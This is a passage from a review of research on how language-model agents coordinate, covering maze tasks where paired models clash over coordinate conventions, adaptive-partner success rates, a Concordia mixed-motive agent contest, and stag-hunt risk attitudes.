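Language models can still end up with clashing conventions. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each saw a map with about half the squares hidden and had to agree on every move by exchanging messages. Most models could at least partly solve the same mazes alone, but nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. In one game, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner, a copy of the same model, read them as column and row.

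In mixed pairs, the score depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did, where 1 means the pair reached the goal. In its opening message, o3 defined the coordinates, gave the starting position and asked for the missing information. When it went second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. Some pairs, such as gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite, scored lower than either model did when paired with a copy of itself.

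These tests mostly measure general reasoning, communication and knowledge of the game. The agents share a goal and have no safe option that avoids relying on each other. The maze results do suggest that agents can resolve clashing conventions by stating a convention before acting on it, an option most agents in the earlier experiments lacked. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are already out of date.

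Partners who adapt can be harder to cooperate with. In *NestRL* (2026), ProAgent, a language-model agent, succeeded every time with partners who did not adapt and 89% of the time with adaptive partners who had the same capabilities as the agent. When the adaptive partners had different capabilities, its success rate fell to 33%, compared with 77% for agents that had trained with adaptive partners.

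The paper also reports the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across partners divided by the average. In the hardest case, it was 0.41 for ProAgent and 0.12 for the trained agents, so ProAgent looks more than three times as variable. Multiplying by the averages gives standard deviations of about 14 and 9 percentage points. Most of the apparent difference comes from ProAgent's low average, so the coefficient has a similar problem to the share retained.

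### Language models with mixed motives

Caution matters more when a partner may have reasons not to cooperate. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 25 teams submitted agents for such situations. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the entries differed only in the code and instructions around it. The scenarios included haggling over prices, deciding whether to join a strike, negotiating an alliance between villages, and playing rounds of the stag hunt, chicken and the prisoner's dilemma on a reality show.

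The final tests used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. In some, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the other characters. In others, copies of it formed the majority and had to keep cooperating despite a few outsiders. Most groups of outsiders were willing to cooperate, but the organisers included some that were not, to see whether the agents would adapt.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent instructed to act rationally. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests overfitting. Some failures came from the small model losing track of its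 task.

The contest's average score does not show whether the agents were too cautious or too trusting. An agent could score near 0.4 either by never cooperating, which does badly when most partners are friendly, or by always cooperating, which does badly with exploiters. Separate scores for cooperative and uncooperative partners would distinguish the two. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their ability to persuade. An agent that can persuade its partner to hunt stag has less need to guard against the partner choosing hare.

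Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, studied attitudes to risk more directly. In a grid game based on the stag hunt, they compared the choices of two language models, LLaMA 3.1 and Mixtral 8x22B, with those of 30 people and two expert judges. The models agreed with the experts more often than with the other participants, and their choices, like people's, shifted between risk-averse and risk-seeking. A designer therefore cannot assume that a language-model partner has a fixed level of caution. But the study compared individual decisions and does not show how well a more cautious model would score with an unfamiliar partner. SRPO's debate experiment did measure this, but only in a task that each model could also attempt alone.
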